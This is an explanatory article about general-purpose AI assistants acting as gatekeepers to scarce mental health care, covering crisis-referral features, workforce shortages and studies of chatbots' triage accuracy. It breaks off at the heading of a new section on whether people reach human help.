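# The risks of AI assistants as gatekeepers to scarce mental health care

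## What does it mean for an AI assistant to be a gatekeeper to mental health care?

A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is an AI chatbot that handles any task, unlike a product made only for mental health care. People write to these assistants about code and recipes, and also about panic attacks, depression and thoughts of suicide, sometimes before they have told any doctor, therapist or relative. The reply can affect whether, when and where they seek human care. In that sense the assistant is a *gatekeeper*, meaning any person, organisation or system whose decision or advice affects whether someone reaches a service. Mental health care is short of staff in much of the world, so if the assistant gives bad advice, someone who needed care may go without it, or someone who could have managed without it may take an appointment that another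 person needed more.

The term "gatekeeper" comes from three fields that use it somewhat differently. In health policy, a gatekeeper controls access to care. A family doctor decides whether a patient may see a specialist, or an insurer decides whether to pay for treatment, a power that US insurers have used heavily in mental health. In suicide prevention, the word means nearly the opposite. A gatekeeper there is someone such as a teacher, sports coach or barber who has taken a short course in noticing warning signs, asking about them directly and bringing the person to help, and who has no power to refuse care. In economics and competition law, a gatekeeper is a company that stands between users and suppliers, as an app store does between phone owners and software developers, and whose rankings and defaults determine which suppliers most users see.

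A general-purpose assistant is most like a barber who has taken a short course in mental health, since it hears about distress early and can refer people to care. But a barber talks to a few dozen people a week and knows the town, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. When OpenAI changes a default reply, it changes which services all of them hear about, much as an app store controls which apps its users see. Unlike an insurer, the assistant can't refuse to cover someone's care.

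### Hard gates and soft gates

An insurer's approval rule is a *hard gate* because a patient without approval can get no care, or none they can afford. An AI assistant is a *soft gate* because it gives advice, which a person may ignore. Anyone in the United States can call or text 988, the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, without asking ChatGPT first. But an assistant's advice still seems to influence whether people get care.

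Sometimes a person tells only an AI assistant about a problem. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She died by suicide. No hard gate stood between her and care, because she already had a therapist, but the therapist did not know about the suicidal thoughts. Her case cannot establish that a different reply would have saved her, but it does show that a person can have access to care and still have only a soft gate between her and anyone who might act.

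Many other people are not looking for care. According to the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025), a US government report, 29.5 million American adults with a mental illness received no treatment for it in 2024, and only about 6.1 million of them perceived an unmet need. Some of the other 23 million had mild conditions and may have been right that they didn't need treatment. The rest are unlikely to seek care unless a person or a chatbot first suggests it.

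An AI assistant can also limit access to care without openly refusing it. An insurer that refuses treatment normally has to tell the patient, who can appeal. A person whose assistant offers breathing exercises and never mentions a doctor has no refusal to appeal against and may not realise that there was a decision.

All of this assumes that people take an assistant's advice to some degree. If users ignored every referral, an assistant's failure to refer them would matter little too. How much power a soft gate has is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ a good deal between someone who was already thinking of calling a clinic and someone who was not.

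### One conversation, step by step

Dana, a hypothetical user, is 34 and lives in a rural American county. Late one night she asks an assistant to help word an email requesting time off. A few messages later she adds that she has barely slept for weeks and that her family would be better off without her. She makes this *disclosure* during a task about something else and does not ask for help with it.

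The next step is *recognition*, in which the system has to pick that remark out of an ordinary conversation. Companies train the model itself to respond to signs of distress, and some also run a classifier, a small separate AI model that scans conversations and flags those containing such signs, as Anthropic does on Claude's website. Signs are harder to recognize when they appear in different conversations a week apart. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one remedy, "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

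The assistant then judges how urgently Dana needs care and what kind she needs, which clinicians call *triage*. She might need an ambulance, a crisis counsellor tonight, an appointment within a fortnight, or a few nights' sleep. *Under-triage* is recommending less urgent care than she needs, such as suggesting a therapist directory when she has a plan to end her life. *Over-triage* is recommending more urgent care than she needs, such as urging her to go to an emergency department when she is exhausted and sad but in no danger.

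An assistant can judge urgency correctly and still choose the wrong resource. *Referral* covers everything from naming a phone number to booking an appointment, and even a phone number has to be for the right kind of service. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, lists regular therapy among the things crisis lines are not suited for. If Dana has moderate depression that needs months of treatment, a crisis line may help her through the night but leave the depression untreated. A company's interests could also influence the choice through *steering*, which means directing people to an option because it benefits the intermediary rather than because it suits them best.

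The *handoff* is the step between the recommendation and the first contact with a person. In a *warm handoff*, someone connects Dana directly to a human helper. Otherwise, she gets contact details and has to reach out herself. If she does, her chance of getting through depends on the line's *answer rate*, the share of calls, texts or chats routed to it that a counsellor answers.

The conversation can also end in *non-referral*, where the assistant responds to Dana's distress itself, perhaps kindly and well, without suggesting a human service. This is an error only if she needed one. Non-referral is probably the right outcome for a student who is nervous the night before an exam, and sending every such student to a counsellor would do little to help the students or the counsellors.

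Judging a system across many people like Dana requires a few more terms. *Sensitivity* is the share of people who need a given level of care whom the system identifies. *Positive predictive value* is the share of people flagged for that level of care who need it. The two can differ greatly when the need is rare. Suppose that 1,500 in every million users need crisis help in a given week, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people who need help and 9,985 who do not. Sensitivity is 90%, but positive predictive value is 1,350 out of 11,335, or about 12%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

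The company can change these numbers by adjusting the *referral threshold*, the estimated probability of need above which the system refers a person. A lower threshold refers more of the people who need care, but also more of those who don't. A positive predictive value of 12% may be acceptable if a referral is a line of text with a phone number, but it would be much worse if every referral took an hour of a psychiatrist's time.

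### How scarce the care is

On 2 December 2025, 137 million people, or 40% of the US population, lived in federally designated Mental Health Professional Shortage Areas, according to the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis. The trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health gives a figure of about 122 million for 2024. It reports that an area generally qualifies when it has at least 30,000 residents per psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high. This threshold is rather high, since a town of 29,000 people with one psychiatrist would normally not qualify. Because the ratio counts psychiatrists, the 137 million figure is also only a rough guide to whether a given resident can find a counsellor.

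*Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*, a table from the health policy research organisation KFF, shows that supply meets about 27% of need in the shortage areas and that another 6,800 practitioners would be enough to remove the designations. That is a much more modest goal than treating everyone who needs treatment. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis projects that by 2038, if present patterns continue, the country will have 48% of the psychologists, 50% of the adult psychiatrists and 55% of the mental health counsellors needed to meet demand.

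The same federal report cites an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services, and a 2022 finding that six in ten psychologists were not accepting new patients. In 2021, 45% of rural counties had no psychologist, compared with 16% of urban ones. Among adults with a mental illness who felt they needed services and did not get them, 65% gave cost as a main reason. An assistant can therefore give someone like Dana a correct referral that leads to a full list, a seven-week wait or an unaffordable bill. Emergency services are short of staff too. NRI's *BH Crisis Workforce Shortages, 2026* (2026), a survey of US states, found the worst gaps in mobile crisis teams and short-term crisis residences, and smaller but still significant ones in call centres.

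In England, the longest queues for mental health care are for children. NHS Alliance reports that 417,996 children and young people were still waiting for a first contact with mental health services in the three months to April 2026, up from 359,141 a year earlier. Half of them had waited more than 328 days since referral. For three months earlier, NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, reported 396,802 waiting, with a median of 321 days. These medians cover only children still in the queue, where long waits accumulate, so they overstate how long a typical referred child waits to be seen. The queue is growing even though services made more first contacts in the latest period (220,209) than in the same months of 2025 (199,189).

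Mental health care is far scarcer in most of the world than in high-income countries. *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*, published by PAHO, the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, reports a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, with extreme shortages in low- and middle-income countries. High-income countries spend up to $65 per person a year on mental health, while some low-income countries spend as little as four cents. An assistant's advice to see a therapist may make sense in Boston, but in a district without one it is close to no referral at all, whatever the assistant's designers intended.

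### How many people bring their distress to an assistant

Good population figures are hard to find. Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and one in four use them daily, but these figures cover use for any purpose. The same article reports an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 licensed psychologists, 77% of whom had spoken with patients who used AI for added support. A psychologist with only one such patient counts toward the 77%, so the figure doesn't show what share of patients use AI this way.

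EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* describes a February 2025 Sentio University survey of 499 American adults who had an ongoing mental health condition and had used a chatbot. Of these, 49% used one for mental health support. Asked why, 90% cited accessibility and 70% cited affordability. The sample excluded people who had never tried a chatbot, so 49% is not the rate among all people with mental illness. The reasons are perhaps more informative than the rate, because they are what one would expect from people whom cost and waiting times had already kept from getting care.

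OpenAI is the main source of data on the most serious cases. In October 2025 it estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, which is the 1,500 in a million used in the worked example above. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. The company warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. The estimates also leave out anyone who says nothing explicit. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the earlier rates still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and some 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. NPR's *ChatGPT has a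 feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 estimate almost a year later for its own count of more than a million users a week.

### What the assistants do now

The most common response is a message that points to a crisis line. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that, as of August 2025, ChatGPT referred people who expressed suicidal intent to 988 in the US, the Samaritans in the UK, and an online directory elsewhere. In the same post, the company suggested a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT. OpenAI has since brought in ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of helplines, and ChatGPT now shows local services that users can contact with one click. A small "Help is available" note may also appear when the system detects possible distress.

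Claude uses ThroughLine as well. A banner with local helplines appears when the classifier flags a conversation, and Anthropic's written protocol also calls for it when people ask how to help someone else or when fiction centres on suicide. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a second resource, a five-minute safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, in which people note their warning signs, what helps them cope and whom they can contact. Anthropic writes there that it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. This low referral threshold is defensible for a banner that a user can dismiss in a second.

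*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced Google's redesigned help module for Gemini and a "one-touch" panel that appears when there are signs of a suicidal crisis and lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation, whereas Claude's banner, once shown, does not return for about two hours. Google also promised $30 million over three years to help hotlines around the world expand their capacity, at least acknowledging that someone has to handle the referrals.

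None of this is a warm handoff, since OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they do not share users' conversations with crisis lines. There is a good privacy reason for that, but it means that Dana, having finally told someone, must start again with a stranger. The dedicated features also focus on crises, so for the larger group of people who need a clinician in the coming weeks, much depends on what the model happens to write. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, credited Claude with providing crisis resources when users signalled self-harm or a serious emergency, but concluded that a multi-use assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer.

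A newer kind of feature alerts someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that lets an adult nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. The setting began to roll out on 7 May 2026. If the automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact first. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggests checking in. The notice doesn't include a transcript.

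Human review should reduce false alarms, but reviewers are scarce too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has millions of ChatGPT messages to review and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Trusted Contact also can't help people who never find it. When NPR looked into the feature in September 2026, the reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked ChatGPT's voice version about it, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts, and that adoption had been "good", but gave no numbers.

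Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the trusted contact feature before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder to follow while very upset. People in her focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, wanted to make this kind of arrangement in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a bot could overcome the belief that one is a burden to others, which holds many people back. If she is right, the people who set up a trusted contact will tend to be those who already find it easier to confide in someone.

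Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) announced that Meta AI would notify a supervising parent when a teenager's chat suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. Meta AI already directed these teenagers to helplines and trusted adults. iGeeksBlog's *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm* reports that people review the flagged chats and that the alerts, which launched in four countries, reach only parents who have turned on Meta's supervision tools and linked the teenager's account. Meta is also developing a way to notify emergency responders of imminent danger, according to ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk*. That would go well beyond advice, because an ambulance could arrive even if the person didn't want one.

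OpenAI has sent parents similar alerts since it introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in August 2026 it announced a separate ChatGPT for Teens with stronger protections. Common Sense Media tested that product and judged it unsafe. Its head of AI programmes, Robbie Torney, said the announcements would lead parents to believe the chatbot would alert them if their child was in trouble, and that in testing it behaved much like the previous version (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported that the alerts to parents were among the safeguards that failed. These were tests rather than records of real teenagers, so they don't show how often an alert fails in a real emergency. Still, a parent who counts on the alert may watch less closely than one who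 never had it.

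## How accurately do assistants judge who needs a clinician and how soon?

Crisis banners deal with acute danger, but an assistant also has to judge whether someone like Dana needs help tonight, this week or later. Most evidence on how well assistants do this comes from tests with simulated patients. Researchers write a short description of a patient, called a *vignette*, decide how urgently that patient needs care, and compare the assistant's advice with their own. No real patient takes part, so these tests can't show whether the advice would harm anyone.

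### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most relevant to Dana. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with a risk to dependent children. For each combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote four cases, one at each of four levels of urgency. Routine cases need only self-care or an appointment the person already has, intermediate cases need an assessment within a week, urgent cases need one within 24 to 48 hours, and emergencies need one immediately. One of the psychiatrists checked all 112 cases and rejected none.

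Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote the cases as messages from an ordinary person, either the patient or someone close to them. In each trial, a chatbot received one message and was told to choose one of the four levels without asking questions. Six of the 1,680 trials failed and could not be rerun because the two Grok models involved were no longer available.

The chatbots recognised most emergencies but under-triaged 23 of 415 (5.5%), advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours in all 23. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.8% to 15.9%) because the misses cluster in a few cases and a few models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3 made 14 of the 23 errors, while seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made none.

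Below the emergency level they did much worse:

| Level of the case | Rated correctly | Rated too urgent | Rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46% | 54% | not possible |
| Intermediate (within a week) | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Urgent (24 to 48 hours) | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Emergency (now) | 94% | not possible | 6% |

The chatbots got an average of 19.6% of the 28 intermediate cases right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, and four of them got none right. Overall accuracy, averaged across the four levels, ranged from 42.0% for GPT-4o to 71.8% for Grok-4. Of the 786 errors, 763 were too urgent, though about 95% of errors were off by only one level.

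These errors make an "emergency" rating less informative than the 94% suggests. The chatbots correctly sent 392 emergencies to immediate care, but they also sent 200 cases that could have waited a day or two. At most 66% of their emergency ratings were therefore correct (the positive predictive value), in a test where a quarter of the cases were emergencies. Emergencies are far rarer among ordinary users, so the figure would probably be much lower.

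The prompt was not the main cause. In a second run, Weilnhammer and colleagues left out the four definitions and asked only for one sentence of advice, including when to seek any medical assessment. The chatbots again caught 96.2% of emergencies and did worst on intermediate cases (29.8%). They also erred towards urgency again, with 39.6% of recommendations too urgent and 1.4% not urgent enough.

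### Which emergencies they missed

The 23 misses came from only nine of the 28 emergency cases. Seven chatbots under-triaged a person with severe panic disorder who had eaten too little for five days, was badly short of sleep and could not stay safe without supervision. Five under-triaged someone with advanced dementia and acute delirium who was refusing food, fluids and critical medication. One under-triaged a depressed single parent whose three young children had no adequate food or safe supervision.

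The researchers read the chatbots' explanations. In 20 of the 23 misses, the chatbot described the deterioration or danger accurately but still chose "urgent", often because the person had no suicidal plan, was not violent or lacked some other classic sign of an emergency. In another, Llama 4 Maverick described an armed man's attempt to break into a neighbour's home as an immediate risk but recommended action within 24 to 48 hours. In the last two, the chatbots chose the lower category but recommended immediate hospital care in their written advice, so these were partly errors of labelling.

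None of the nine cases had suicide as its main risk. Perhaps companies have trained their models so heavily to look for suicidal intent that the models treat its absence as a sign of lower urgency, although the study can't establish this. If so, the people most at risk of being wrongly told they can wait are those who have stopped eating, become confused or lost the ability to look after their children. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 misses and in nearly every other trial, so these ratings would not have warned anyone of the errors.

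### Good at ranking, bad at drawing lines

Triage requires both ranking cases by urgency and deciding how urgent a case must be to be seen tomorrow rather than this week. Two teachers who rank thirty essays identically would still often disagree on marks if one gave an A to the best three and the other to the best fifteen.

Weilnhammer and colleagues think the chatbots struggle mostly with setting the cut-offs between levels. They measured ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The chatbots' scores ranged only from 0.785 to 0.867, while their accuracy ranged from about 42% to 72%, and a chatbot's ranking score was a poor guide to its accuracy. A statistical model that gave each chatbot its own cut-offs fitted the answers much better than one with shared cut-offs. Letting the chatbots differ in their ability to tell levels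 apart barely improved the fit.

The researchers then gave each chatbot a fixed correction rule that converts its labels into other labels without changing their order. For a chatbot that overstates urgency, the rule might change every "urgent" to "intermediate". They fitted the rules using the chatbots' answers to the messages Claude had written, then applied them to answers to new messages GPT-5.4 had written about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none of the 13 chatbots still available caught fewer emergencies.

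This is fairly good news for the companies, because moving a cut-off should be easier than improving a model's psychiatric judgment. But the new messages described the same 112 people, so the corrections might work less well for other people. Reducing over-triage might also cause chatbots to miss more emergencies, since those that missed the fewest also tended to exaggerate urgency the most.

### Clinicians disagree about the middle too

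All of these figures treat the intended urgency of each case as the right answer. To check it, the researchers had 50 clinicians rate the cases, with each case getting five to eight ratings. Two clinicians who read the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time. A clinician and a chatbot agreed only slightly less often, 58.2% of the time. Fleiss' kappa among the clinicians was 0.502, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

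The clinicians may not have been the best judges available. They held medical licences, but they were recruited through an online platform and spent under two minutes on each case. Only one of the 50 had psychiatry recorded as a specialty, and 38 had a specialty that was unknown or too vague to classify. Experienced emergency psychiatrists might agree more often.

At least three-quarters of the raters agreed on a single level for 62 of the cases, of which 29 were emergencies and only six were intermediate. The clinicians also tended to see more urgency than the vignettes' designers had intended. On cases with a clear consensus, the chatbots' over-triage rate was 36.1% against the intended levels but 23.1% against the clinicians' levels, so some of the apparent excess caution came from the intended levels being too low by the clinicians' standard. Even by that standard, the chatbots overestimated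 urgency 214 times and underestimated it 37 times. They also missed more emergencies than when judged against the intended levels, 35 of 430 (8.1%).

The correct answer is therefore fairly firm for emergencies, but much less so for people who need to see someone this week. A written standard can help clinicians agree. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a study of an open-source safety test called VERA-MH, found that clinicians who used a shared scoring guide to rate chatbots' handling of suicide risk reached an agreement score of 0.77. They rated the chatbots' behaviour, not the patients' urgency, so the figure isn't directly comparable with agreement about urgency. Clinicians can also agree on a scoring guide that is wrong. Showing that a threshold is right would require data on what happened to people who waited, which Weilnhammer and colleagues did not collect.

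The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the study and had no role in its design or analysis, though two authors work there. Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings as part of its product development. Two authors work for Microsoft and own its stock, and the lead author is a Microsoft contractor. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was not among the 15 chatbots. The authors plan to release the cases, individual ratings and raw answers on publication, which would let people without these ties check the work.

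### Why ChatGPT Health did so much worse

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026 for health questions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies (51.6%), recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. It was most accurate on the middle levels of urgency, with 93.0% accuracy on semi-urgent cases and 76.9% on urgent ones, and least accurate at both extremes, which is nearly the reverse of the psychiatric results.

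The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood tests. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, which gave 960 answers. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted 13.3% of the time when the message included such a comment and 3.3% when it did not. Most of those shifts were towards less urgent care. An assistant might also recommend less urgent care for a depressed person whose family insists that nothing is wrong, although the study didn't test that separately.

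The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different cases. All 64 emergency answers came from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 answers. The 51.6% failure rate therefore applies to two conditions, neither of them psychiatric, and doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The studies also used different urgency scales. "Semi-urgent" meant seeing a doctor within weeks, whereas the psychiatric study's intermediate level meant within one week, which is harder to distinguish from "within 48 hours".

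The required answer format also affected the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same 60 vignettes in several formats. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the message was in a patient's words and the models could answer freely, but 21% when the same message required a one-letter answer.

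The answers themselves make much of that 50% look less alarming. All of them fell in the 24-to-48-hour category, but they typically advised being seen the same day and going to the emergency department if, for instance, a glucose reading was high. The AI models that scored the answers had to choose a single category for this conditional advice. Across all the free-text answers, 60% made the urgency depend on something the user had yet to check or report. The physician who audited the scoring also doubted that the asthma case needed an emergency department at all. In the original study, by contrast, three physicians working from published guidelines had agreed on urgency almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.90. Still, Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected a new answer for each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring.

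The third difference may be the product's built-in threshold for referring patients to emergency care. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the vignettes and separately asked several models how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. The models ranked the cases very well, with AUROC scores of 0.95 to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies while wrongly referring about 10% of the other cases. The other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of the other cases.

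Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health at the time, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, without more unnecessary referrals. Like the psychiatric study, this suggests that a model can rate a case as serious and still recommend too little care because its threshold is too high. However, the threshold can't fully explain the missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's estimates of seriousness should have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The main analysis also rests on the same four emergency vignettes. When the researchers counted borderline cases as emergencies too, the ranking scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.94.

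The ban on questions also weakens the test, because people can go back and forth with a chatbot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a single-message test scores the first reply as if the conversation ended there. But a longer conversation helps only if the user supplies the information the assistant needs.

### When the crisis banner appeared

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked whether ChatGPT Health showed its "Help is available" banner, which links to the 988 crisis line. They used seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical findings, and collected 224 answers to the resulting 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only four vignettes and was absent from all 160 answers to the other ten.

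One scenario described a 27-year-old who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only the symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also contained normal blood test results, which do not show whether someone is suicidal. Across the three scenarios in which the person had identified a method, only one of six vignettes triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably when the person had not thought about a method. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote the study, was especially concerned about these results.

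The banner is separate from the written advice, which in all 32 answers told the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The physicians had judged that advice acceptable. Answers without the banner still referred the person to a doctor, but they lacked the direct link to someone the person could talk to that night. The researchers collected their main set of answers in January 2026, and OpenAI has since changed its crisis features, so the same test might give different results now.

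Earlier models were uneven in a similar way. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had experts, sort 30 questions about suicide by risk, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT and Claude answered all of the very-low-risk questions directly, and that all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. They were inconsistent on the questions between those levels. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of the high-risk questions, the second-highest risk level.

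The RAND study tested whether a chatbot would answer a question, not whether it could judge how soon a person needs care. But the review describes the same weakness in studies of risk assessment. In a test with fictional veterans, three chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every one of them.

### What is lost when users supply the facts

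The messages in the psychiatric study had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to judge the case. Dana, by contrast, wrote only a sentence or two in the middle of a request about an email. Chatbots that overestimate urgency when given all the relevant facts might well underestimate it when given very few.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios and were asked to imagine being the patient. Participants chose one of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups could consult an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

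When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

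The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but nearly always did so when given the whole scenario. Participants then failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions, which were mixed with wrong ones. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important facts, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording could also change the advice substantially. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

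Testing with simulated patients would not have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient, it chose the right care 57.3% of the time, and its results only weakly predicted how real people did on the same scenarios. This is also a reason for caution about the psychiatric study, in which an AI model wrote all the messages.

The trial is also limited because its participants were not ill, the researchers collected the data in 2024, and none of the ten scenarios was psychiatric. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the free-text answers included at least one direct question to the patient. But psychiatric urgency depends heavily on facts that a person may be ashamed of or unable to see. Someone in a manic episode may ask for help with a business plan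 and never mention that they have barely slept for a week, because they don't see it as a symptom.

### Tests of newer models

All but one of the models in the psychiatric study came out between March 2025 and March 2026. Researchers have since tested later models, though on somewhat different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Among high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. None of the three over-triaged more than 7.3% of cases, so chatbots don't always overstate urgency as strongly as they did in the psychiatric study.

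The broadest test of recent models on mental health is *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 cases, including ordinary grief three weeks after a spouse's death. Each case came in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. Many models answered clinicians much as a colleague would and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. The researchers recorded which treatments the models named and whether they suggested seeing a professional, but set no correct answers because experts disagree about them. The study therefore measures how often models refer people to a professional, but not how often those referrals are appropriate.

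| Test | Models | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro; Grok-3 and Grok-4; DeepSeek-V3.2; Llama 4 Maverick; Mistral Large 2512; Qwen3-235B | Psychiatric urgency |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, running on GPT-5-mini | Medical urgency and the crisis banner |
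| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, replication | GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | The same medical cases in other formats |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5; DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | Thresholds on the same medical cases |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Laypeople's decisions with an assistant |
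| McBain and colleagues at RAND | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Answers to questions about suicide |
| Flathers and colleagues | 41 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6 | Mental health recommendations, with no answer key |

Newer models don't necessarily triage better, even though they are likely to have more medical knowledge. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four families. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Gemini Pro and 6.8 for Grok, and fell by 5.4 for Claude Sonnet and 2.7 for GPT-5. The share of emergencies identified hardly changed for GPT-5, rose a little for Claude Sonnet and Grok, and fell slightly for Gemini Pro despite its large gain in accuracy.

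## Do people reach human help after an assistant points them to it?

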